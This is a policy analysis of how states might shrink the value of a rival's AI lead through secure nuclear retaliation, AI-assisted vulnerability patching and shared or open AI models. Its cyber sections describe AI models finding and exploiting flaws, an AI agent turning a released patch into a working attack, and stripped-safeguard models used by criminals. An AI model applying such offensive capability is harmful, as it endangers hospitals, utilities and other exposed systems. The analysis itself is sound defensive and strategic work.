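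These measures deter an attacker only if it knows enough about them to doubt that a strike would succeed, but too much openness would help it find targets. A state might therefore show a rival that it has hundreds of decoys without revealing which launchers are real, or announce that a backup communication system exists without explaining how it works. Verification is less of a problem here than in most agreements, because not knowing the details makes the attacker more cautious.

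Protecting nuclear retaliation leaves much of an AI lead's value intact. The leader could still grow faster, win a conventional fight over territory that neither side considers vital, or press a rival with demands that are each too small to justify a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leader that builds up overwhelming conventional strength, sabotages the rival's industry in deniable ways and asks for one concession at a time. Nuclear forces also could not save the Soviet Union from political collapse in 1991, even though they could have destroyed the United States.

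### The treaty that kept both sides exposed

In the 1960s both superpowers began building defences against ballistic missiles. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence, feared that each would respond to the other's interceptors by building more missiles. When he explained this to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Glassboro in 1967, Kosygin rejected the idea that defensive weapons could be dangerous. The Soviet leadership later changed its mind. American support for missile defence was weak, and in 1969 a Senate amendment to stop spending on the system failed on a tied vote.

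Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, which a protocol reduced to one site in 1974. It banned any defence of the whole country and the development of interceptors based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers. Both sides had agreed to leave most of their cities open to retaliation, so better interceptors could do little to protect a country that struck first. A lead in interceptor technology therefore lost much of its strategic value.

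Each country checked the treaty mainly with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with them. This worked because interceptors need launch sites and large radars, which satellites can see. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one further inland could help run a national missile defence. In 1983 American satellites revealed a huge Soviet radar inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, and it took until 1989 for the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to admit that it broke the treaty. His government then dismantled it.

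The treaty also let either side leave after six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the United States needed protection from states such as North Korea and from terrorists. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

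The legal limit disappeared in six months, but useful missile defence took much longer. The first new interceptors went into Alaskan silos in 2004. The United States now has 44, according to Pimpale, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at a single site, although they are meant to defend the whole country. The cost and physical difficulty of missile defence probably did more than the treaty to keep Russian retaliation secure. The treaty also provided reassurance, which was harder to rebuild. Fearon thinks the withdrawal contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles and bypass missile defence.

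### Golden Dome and the forces it faces

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence system, now called Golden Dome, that would protect the United States against Russia and China as well as smaller states. His administration estimated that building it would take about three years. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty would have banned. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

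Orbital interceptors are an expensive defense because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At that ratio, the 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale imagines could stop only about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer of the faster modern types.

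A missile defence that would fail against a full attack could still stop the few warheads that survive a first strike. Pimpale gives each of the 44 US interceptors about a 55 percent chance of hitting. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, it would have a 96 percent chance of stopping each one but could engage only 11, which would be useless against an attack of 100. If a first strike had already destroyed 95 of those warheads, the United States could fire at least eight interceptors at each of the remaining five, and the chance that any got through would be below 1 percent. Decoys and multiple warheads would make the real odds much worse for the defence, but the calculation shows why Russia and China object to systems that American officials have long described as limited.

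An AI lead could strengthen that fear. If AI made interceptors much cheaper, a network that began as protection against North Korea could expand faster than China could build missiles. Chinese planners have to consider what Golden Dome might become as well as what it can do now.

China and Russia are changing their forces in ways that make a disarming strike harder. Besides digging hundreds of silos, China tested a weapon in 2021 that travelled partly around the Earth before gliding towards its target, so it could approach from directions that American radars do not cover well. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed nuclear missiles for launch from land, sea and air. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, expects China's growing arsenal to force the United States to plan for deterring two major nuclear rivals at once, which it has never had to do. Russia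 has developed hypersonic weapons and said in October 2025 that it had tested Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Most of these programmes began before governments worried about an AI lead, so they are not evidence of a response to AI, but they would still reduce what such a lead could achieve.

The two countries could try to agree on new limits instead. Pimpale suggests caps on satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but he expects the leading state to refuse because only the laggard would benefit. In 1972, by contrast, both sides could build missile defences and wanted to avoid the expense. Yet a leader could gain from a limit if it made the laggard less likely to attack its data centres or ready its own missiles for faster launch. An agreement would do better to start with interceptors and satellites, which would be far easier to count than the computing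 power used to develop them.

### What protection costs

The most obvious drawback is a larger nuclear arsenal. Doubling the launchers in the worked example raises the chance of retaliation from 63 to 87 percent, but a rival may see the same launchers as preparation for a first strike and build more of its own. This danger has been greater since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired. Decoys and communications are less threatening because neither is a weapon.

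A government that fears losing its missiles or leaders to a disarming strike within minutes may also plan to launch on warning, before it has confirmed that an attack is real. A false alarm could then start a war. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes an automated system, like the Soviet "dead hand", that some American analysts favour. It could preserve deterrence but weaken human control of nuclear launch. More survivable submarines and communications make such measures less tempting, because a government that knows it can retaliate later has time to check whether an attack is real.

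Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression of a disarming capability could feed that fear. A government that wanted to devalue its own AI lead would therefore have reason not to boast about how well it can find submarines, even if the boast was true.

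Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so these measures do not protect them directly. American allies such as Japan and South Korea depend on the United States to retaliate for them, and they become less secure if Washington is less willing to take that risk. States outside any alliance have only the other measures, such as cyber defence or access to the leader's models. If nuclear weapons seemed to be the only reliable protection against a rival's AI, more governments would want them. For years, polls in South Korea have found that about 70 percent of the public favours a national bomb.

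## Stronger cyber defence as a way to make offensive AI worth less

A country without nuclear weapons can still make a rival's AI lead less useful by fixing vulnerabilities in its own software. Vulnerabilities are mistakes in a program that let an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as copying a hospital's records or stopping a water pump, and hackers often use them to break in. Once an organisation installs a patch, which is an update that corrects the mistake, an attack that relies on that mistake fails, however good the attacker's AI is.

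### How repairs shrink a lead

The most capable AI systems now find vulnerabilities much faster than people do. The first state or company to have such a system can use the flaws it finds to attack, or report them so that others can fix them. If defenders fix most of the flaws before rivals reach the same level, the rivals will find few openings. The leader also loses ways to attack, because its rivals run many of the same browsers, operating systems and servers, and a published fix closes openings in their networks too.

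The value of an offensive lead is roughly the number of worthwhile targets open to attack multiplied by how long they stay open. In an invented example, state B has 1,000 important systems with flaws that only a new AI tool can find, and state A gets the tool ten months before B. If B repairs nothing, A's lead is worth 10,000 target-months. If B's operators fix 60 percent of the systems after two months, all 1,000 are open for two months and 400 for the other eight, which reduces the lead's value to 5,200 target-months.

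| Who repairs, and how much | Value of A's lead over B (target-months) | A's systems still open when B gets the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Both, 60% after two months | 5,200 | 400 |
| Both, 60% after one month | 4,600 | 400 |
| Both, 90% after two months | 2,800 | 100 |
| Only A, 90% after two months | 10,000 | 100 |

Fixing more systems reduces the value of offensive AI more than fixing them sooner does. If only one side repairs its systems, it can still attack the other as effectively as before, while the other can do little in return. The unrepaired side then has more to fear than if neither had repaired anything.

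The formula counts every target equally, although one electricity grid may matter more than 500 offices. It also doesn't account for intruders who broke in before a patch was installed and left a hidden way back, since the patch doesn't remove them.

In a 2019 article, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both search harder for software flaws, the extra effort can help attackers at first and defenders later. While each side has found only a few flaws, a new one found by an attacker is probably one the defender has missed. Once both sides have found nearly all of them, the defender has probably already fixed any flaw the attacker finds.

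### Who got the tools first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, but gave it only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it limited access because the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided outside evidence that the lead was real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. This is a better test of offensive ability than finding a single flaw, because a real intruder has to get in, move between machines and take control without a person planning each step. But the ranges had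 no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could defeat a well-guarded network.

Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, mostly companies whose software many others depend on. In June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that defenders had six to 12 months before many other AI companies would have similar models, possibly without safeguards.

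OpenAI's Daybreak programme followed Glasswing and had signed up about 2,000 organisations by September, according to Cyber Daily. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer blocks on security work. Daybreak Red adds specialised models that can also write working attacks, which researchers use to confirm that a flaw is dangerous. In OpenAI's own test, its specialised model carried out 95 percent of advanced requests, against 2 percent for the general model under Blue.

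On 1 September OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers would get its advanced cyber functions at first, followed by Daybreak Blue users.

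The restrictions may be sincere, but the companies also make money by selling to defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive tools as a critical source of revenue. Such sales give a company a commercial reason to stress both the danger and its ability to help.

### What the defenders repaired

Anthropic publishes the best figures on its scanning of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Its public dashboard showed these totals for the year to 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

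| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. In May they had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious flaws, or 14 percent. The two figures cover different ranges of severity, but neither is a sign that repairs were catching up. People still have to check each report, write a fix and test it. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

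An outside count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, was lower, at 202 fixes in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) and 217 by November (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Part of the difference from Anthropic's count may come from fixes that maintainers release without announcing them, since Anthropic looks for these itself. On either count, most of the reported flaws were still open.

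Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited group of partners and counts flaws found, so it doesn't measure how many systems became safer.

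The results from OpenAI's newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, are also hard to interpret. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays two accounts of the model's work on Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, maintainers had patched all 948 flaws it found. TechCrunch made the weaker claim that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 "potential issues". The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, so the cost of finding flaws is unlikely to be what keeps governments from strengthening their defences.

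Some of the clearest evidence that a software fix stopped attacks comes from Poland. The national cyber agency, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software from MikroTik, a maker of network equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and the agency confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

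No independent measure yet shows how much these programmes have reduced attacks overall. The number of patches can't show this either, because attackers ignore most flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported in November that researchers and companies had catalogued about 95,000 flaws in 2026, but only about 200 of them appeared on the US government's list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. That list can't include flaws used in attacks that nobody has noticed. Fixing ten flaws that a rival's intelligence service relies on might do far more to devalue an AI lead than fixing 10,000 that nobody would have used.

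### Hospitals, factories and late updates

A software patch protects a computer only once it is installed. Hospitals and factories are often slow to install patches because an update can interrupt treatment or stop a production line, and some of their machines remain in use after software support ends. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry spread around the world through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It disrupted about a third of the hospital organisations in England's public health service and halted production at several Renault and Nissan factories.

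In November 2026 attackers were still exploiting flaws in Cisco and Openwave products for which patches already existed, according to The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026). AI has increased the number of updates to install. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, compared with an average of about 100 a month the year before. Hackaday noted the burden on the staff who test and install these fixes.

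Publishing a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google's security researchers found at least one operation in which an AI agent turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. Any organisation that hasn't updated is then exposed to criminals as well as to the state with the best AI. The winner's advantage, W, may fall because the leader is no longer the only one able to attack, but a hospital that hasn't updated is in more danger than before.

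Funding the slowest defenders would therefore probably reduce the value of a lead in offensive AI more than another scan of software that already has a capable security team. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that water systems, electricity companies and other essential services have long lacked the budgets and staff to protect themselves. In September OpenAI promised them $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. It had already helped American states and utilities after attacks on water systems. Their teams developed patches and confirmed that they worked without interrupting the water supply, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

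IFP, an American think tank, calls a field "offense-dominant" when nobody can develop or deploy defences in time to meet a new threat. By that test, a browser company that can update most of its users within days is in a much better position than a hospital whose scanner runs on 15-year-old software. A rival with a lead in offensive AI would therefore probably look for targets like the hospital.

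### The same tool for attack and defence

Access rules can't fully separate defenders from attackers, because both begin by looking for flaws. Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics company, told TechCrunch that he had joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that an OpenAI model then took two hours to find a severe flaw that could have let hackers take over servers. Justicz reported the flaw and the maintainers fixed it, but someone with other intentions could have sold it.

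Stricter checks keep out some attackers and some defenders. Security professionals complained to TechCrunch that limits on the best models hinder their work while criminals use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed, even if those models lag behind on cyber tasks.

A foreign government would find it even harder to tell what official users do with these systems. Under a policy OpenAI announced, every verified American government body qualifies for Daybreak Blue and can ask for Red, which includes testing whether attacks work. OpenAI also supplied technology for Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise run by a NATO-accredited centre. Participants in the exercise built AI agents for cyber operations. All of this may serve defence, but a Chinese analyst could reasonably note that the same staff are learning to attack.

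### The flaws that governments keep

The WannaCry attackers used a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built to spy through a flaw in Windows. The agency had kept the flaw secret for years and told Microsoft only after losing control of the tool. An unidentified group then published the tool online. The United States and Britain later blamed the attack on North Korea.

American agencies use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Officials weigh the flaw's intelligence value against the danger of leaving everyone exposed. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but did not say whether it had used them first. Rivals can see the repairs that follow disclosure, but have to guess which flaws a government has kept.

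Better AI could reduce the value of the secret software flaws that governments keep. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 such flaws and estimated that others would discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year. At that rate, a government with 100 secret flaws would still have about 84 after three years. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 percent, an illustrative figure, the government would have about 12. In an early sign of such a change, the developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, have seen several cases in which a second researcher independently found a flaw that an AI tool had already identified.

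Faster discovery of software flaws could lead to more intrusions in the short run, even as it shrinks governments' stockpiles of them. An agency that expects a flaw to be found and fixed within months has a reason to use it now, for example by planting hidden access in a rival's power grid.

Published repairs are a fairly credible signal, since a state that reports a flaw gives up the chance to exploit it against anyone who installs the fix. Anthropic has also provided a way to check some of its claims later. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches. Anthropic has used this method since it launched Glasswing in April.

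A government could do the same with flaws it promised to report within, say, 90 days. Rivals could then check whether it had reported every flaw on the list, but not whether it had left its most useful ones off. Hashes also don't answer the security expert Bruce Schneier's objection, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust it without enough data.

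### Allies first

The companies have favoured the United States and its partners. OpenAI says it has helped NATO, the European Union's cyber agency, Ukraine, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Anthropic and the American government jointly vet members of the company's least restricted tier, which covers tests of power grids and flight systems. The policy makes sense if Washington fears Chinese attacks, but it also resembles the case in the last row of the worked example, where one side fixes its own vulnerabilities and keeps its power over the other.

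China benefits from repairs to shared software, since its companies and ministries can install patches for Linux or Firefox like anyone else. It gains much less for its own software, because American companies choose what Glasswing and Daybreak examine. A Chinese official also cannot know whether an American agency is running similar models on Chinese industrial systems and keeping the results to itself. If so, the more visibly the West repairs its own networks, the more threatening its AI lead could look to Chinese officials.

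American officials have their own reason not to share findings with China. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that supply network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, often before a fix exists. The rules also forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

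The official purpose is faster repair, and a short deadline can push a slow manufacturer to act. But an American laboratory that warns a Chinese manufacturer has to assume that Chinese intelligence may learn of the flaw before customers have a patch. Chinese companies also risk a penalty if they tell foreigners first. In late 2021 Alibaba Cloud reported a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a widely used software package, to the American foundation that maintains it. The Chinese ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

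Suspicion of China comes from suspected hacking as well as from its laws. Help Net Security reported that a suspected Chinese espionage group used a hidden flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months in 2026 before VMware's owner released a fix. The two governments could still agree to send flaws in shared software straight to its maintainers and tell their own agencies only once a patch is out. China would have to change its reporting rule and the United States would have to limit which flaws the NSA may keep secret, but neither has offered to do so.

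### Repairs last, but software changes

A new president or party leader can withdraw a pledge, but cannot easily reopen a software flaw once millions of computers have installed the patch.

Defenders can lose access to the tools much more easily. In 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October Anthropic was offering approved defenders a successor, Mythos 5.1, but a foreign hospital or ministry that relied on such a model would have learned that Washington could cut off its access.

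Software also keeps changing, and each new feature can introduce new flaws. Better models find old flaws that earlier models missed. Months after Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 more flaws in Firefox. Some were probably in newer code, but the result suggests that one thorough search doesn't find every flaw. Each new model gives its developer a new list of exploitable flaws, so defenders need early access each time.

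Most of the published repairs concern civilian software. They don't show whether either country has secured its weapons or its nuclear command networks, where a successful cyberattack could do the most damage.

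## Sharing access, benefits and open models

Sharing gives other countries what the leader already has, unlike cyber defence, which limits what the leader can do to them. A trained AI model is a file, so its owner can give away a copy at almost no cost and still keep the original, unlike a state that gives a rival one of its fighter jets. If two governments received the same model on the same day, coming second would matter much less, and the winner's advantage, W, would shrink.

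A leader could develop frontier AI with its rival, share some of the money and services the technology produces, or publish its models. So far only publication happens on a large scale, and companies rather than governments do most of it.

### A laboratory with two owners

Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose the most ambitious plan in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They reject disarmament because AI has so many civilian uses. A state that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but a state that gave up frontier AI would lose new medicines and economic growth along with the weapons. They also reject a simple promise to share, since a government could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one.

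One proposal is to merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, to form "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI funding into it, so that it could hire the best researchers and assemble the most computing power in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. As long as OpenSeek stayed ahead of every other laboratory, each government would know that its rival did not have better AI.

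The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the finished models roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib point out that a state able to run 10,000 times fewer copies than its rival would gain little from having the same model. The equal split may be the hardest part for Washington to accept, because the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If the split covered all of both countries' AI computing power, the United States would give up nearly half of its capacity, and China's would grow more than eightfold.

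A joint laboratory would still leave each side worrying about secret projects. Chinese and American researchers would learn everything OpenSeek knew, and either government could use that knowledge in a national programme that only had to get slightly further than OpenSeek. OpenSeek's size should keep it ahead of a small team of defectors, but size would offer less protection once AI systems did most of the research, because a hidden data centre could then do the work of thousands of people.

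An earlier plan for joint control failed partly because the two sides disagreed about the order of the steps. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activities. American officials wanted the controls working before the United States gave up its bombs, and Soviet officials wanted the bombs gone first. The founders of OpenSeek would have to decide whether OpenAI hands over its models before or after the Chinese government reveals its military AI projects.

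### Knowledge in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a more limited bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard, in return, stops pursuing the most powerful form of the technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

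The model has two states with different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period, either can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. The leading state then decides how much of its extra knowledge to share. Eventually one discovery turns out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, but neither state knows in advance which one it will be. From then on, the winner receives a prize every period and the loser incurs a penalty.

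Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader gains because it is certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research costs 1 per period and succeeds 40 percent of the time. Each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough, so the bargain lasts 25 periods on average. A discovery brings the leader 0.9 per period if only the leader has it, and brings each state 0.45 if both have it. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

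| Leader's head start | Does the laggard accept the bargain? | Does the leader keep sharing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No, it has a good chance of overtaking | Yes | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | No race |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, it has little to fear from a race | Race |

Making defeat less harmful can destroy this bargain. If defeat takes only 1 per period from the loser instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal at any gap, but the leader no longer offers it because it has less to fear from being overtaken, so both states race. This is an important exception to the pattern in the race models described earlier, where a smaller W never made matters worse. It suggests that protecting the loser in other ways, such as with secure nuclear forces, could weaken a leader's motive to share.

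The result depends on the value of ordinary AI progress. If that value is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If it is high, both states do research regardless of the gap between them, and no bargain of this kind can stop them.

The bargain also does little to reduce W where it matters most, because the leader never shares the breakthrough itself. In effect, it compensates the laggard for accepting defeat. A medium-sized country might take that offer, but a great power that expected defeat to threaten its independence probably would not.

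Sharing could speed up a race if the agreement broke down. Suppose the leader starts two discoveries ahead and makes 20 more while the laggard makes none. Without sharing, the leader would be 22 ahead, and the laggard might never catch up. With sharing, the leader is still only two ahead, so the laggard can start racing from close behind. Stafford and Trager treat this as a strength, because the laggard's threat to resume racing gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. But a broken agreement would leave the leader with a close rival, which in *Racing to the Precipice* drives a leader to cut safety.

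The deal can hold even when one side could cheat. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. Secret research isn't worth the expense if the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents are likely and damaging. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but an unlucky leader may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

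The closest real case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The American and Soviet draft barred other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Several states capable of building them objected, and by June 1968 the negotiators had added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Alliances and security guarantees also explain some of that restraint. Stafford and Trager cite studies suggesting that states which receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely, which suggests that the commitment not to build weapons does more to prevent proliferation than access to civilian technology.

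### Money, services and computing time

A leader could instead keep its technology and share the benefits. It might pay other states a fixed part of its AI revenue, offer them supervised use of its models for medicine and science, or reserve computing time for them in its data centres. This would be easier to accept at home than handing over a model, but the payments would have to be large to reduce W much. In the earlier invented example, the winner gains 100 and the second state 20, so W is 0.8. A payment of 10 lowers W to only about 0.67. To bring it below 0.3, the winner would have to pay 30.

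Some benefits strengthen the recipient much more than others do. A cure for malaria barely affects the balance of power, while unrestricted computing time could help a rival design weapons. A leader in AI will be more willing to offer the cure, but a rival that fears domination has more use for the computing time.

Few governments would believe a promise to keep paying after the race is over. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could stop paying, and nobody could make it resume. The promise is therefore least believable in the situation other states fear most.

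Stafford and Trager show how this doubt can prevent a deal. Under a cash agreement the leader keeps all its discoveries, so the gap grows. Suppose that once the leader is five discoveries ahead, the laggard can no longer race effectively and the leader has no reason to pay. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing when the gap reaches four. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying at three. The same reasoning leads each side to plan to break the deal sooner and sooner, until neither will sign it. Cash can still work under other assumptions, for example if discoveries come so slowly that the payments would last a very long time.

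A single large payment in advance has the opposite weakness, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. A third party could hold the money and release it in stages as each side kept its promises. The leader could also put the chips on the laggard's soil. The laggard could then seize them if the leader broke its word, although it would still depend on the leader for spare parts and newer models.

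Such an exchange ended badly with North Korea. In 1994 the United States offered it two civilian reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil if it froze its plutonium programme. Work on the reactors fell years behind. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea restarted its old reactor, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Each government had grounds to say the other had not kept its commitments.

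American policy was moving away from benefit-sharing deals in late 2026, since the November chip rules also restricted rented computing power, which such a deal might offer.

### What full publication would do

Publishing avoids the problem of broken promises, because the recipients already have the model. Gan's model of three racing laboratories includes an ideal version in which each one immediately publishes every finding about AI capabilities. A laboratory that works faster then gets no further ahead, because its rivals have the same findings. Its research also brings the other two closer to dangerous capabilities, so even a laboratory that cares only about its own losses has more to fear from working faster. As a result, the laboratories in this version slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule.

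Gan argues that real releases fall short of this because they are delayed, laboratories keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals.

In this model, a four-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by about 1.36, a seven-month head start by about 1.7, and a full year by 2.5. Laboratories that published everything four months late would therefore have less reason to race, but they would still have some.

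Private research is probably the bigger obstacle. Open weights, the published parameters of a trained model, let anyone with suitable hardware run and modify the model. They don't reveal the training data, the failed experiments or the methods for building the next model. A company can publish weights every few months and still keep most of what would help a competitor overtake it. If only one company published its findings, its rivals would get its work and give nothing back.

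Foreign rivals matter because the model covers a single group of laboratories that share everything. If American laboratories published all their findings and slowed down, Chinese laboratories could use those findings without slowing down, unless they published everything too.

### How far open models trail

A state that relied only on open models would have to wait roughly as long as those models lag behind closed ones. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, reported an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in October 2025. The difference was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of capability, or about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5.

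Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week in April, scored 159.4. The margins of error overlap, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that the lag had earlier been six to ten months. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. The best open model in Epoch's comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

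The true lag may be longer, since developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public tests with private ones, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Suppose a model is worth the same amount every month for a year, until something better replaces it. A state that gets an equivalent after four months receives two-thirds of the value, so W is about 0.33. If the lag is really eight months, the state receives a third, and W is about 0.67. Even one month of exclusive access might be enough for a surprise cyberattack.

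These figures are of little use for judging the contest between the United States and China. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a Chinese laboratory gains nothing from the release of a model it built. Releasing these models mainly helps countries that have no frontier laboratory, such as Brazil or Indonesia. It also reduces the power of both leading states over other countries and lowers the prices American companies can charge. The gap with China would narrow directly only if the leading American companies published their best models.

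### Who gains from a release

Open weights are also available to criminals. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to compare the gains and losses, starting from the observation that withholding a model delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service may steal the model, copy its behaviour through a paid account or use another country's model, whereas a hospital's security team usually can't do any of these.

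In the model's baseline, well-equipped adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and scattered defenders take 1.43 years. Commey assumes these rates rather than measuring them. They imply the following chances of finding a substitute within one year.

| Group | Has a substitute anyway | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Well-equipped adversaries, such as state agencies | 61% | 39 points |
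| Scattered defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers with few resources | Close to 0 | Almost 100 points |

Release therefore helps defenders more than it helps a hostile state, but it helps small-time attackers most. Whether it does more good than harm depends on what each group does with the model. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. Each is best under some assumptions, and the results depend heavily on the chosen input ranges.

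Early access works only if defenders finish their repairs before the public release and before a capable adversary finds a substitute. If trusted defenders need six months on average and publication follows after six months, they have about a 52 percent chance of finishing in time under the baseline figures. Waiting a year before publication raises that chance to 64 percent. Never publishing would raise it only to 68 percent, because some adversaries would still find a substitute before the defenders finished.

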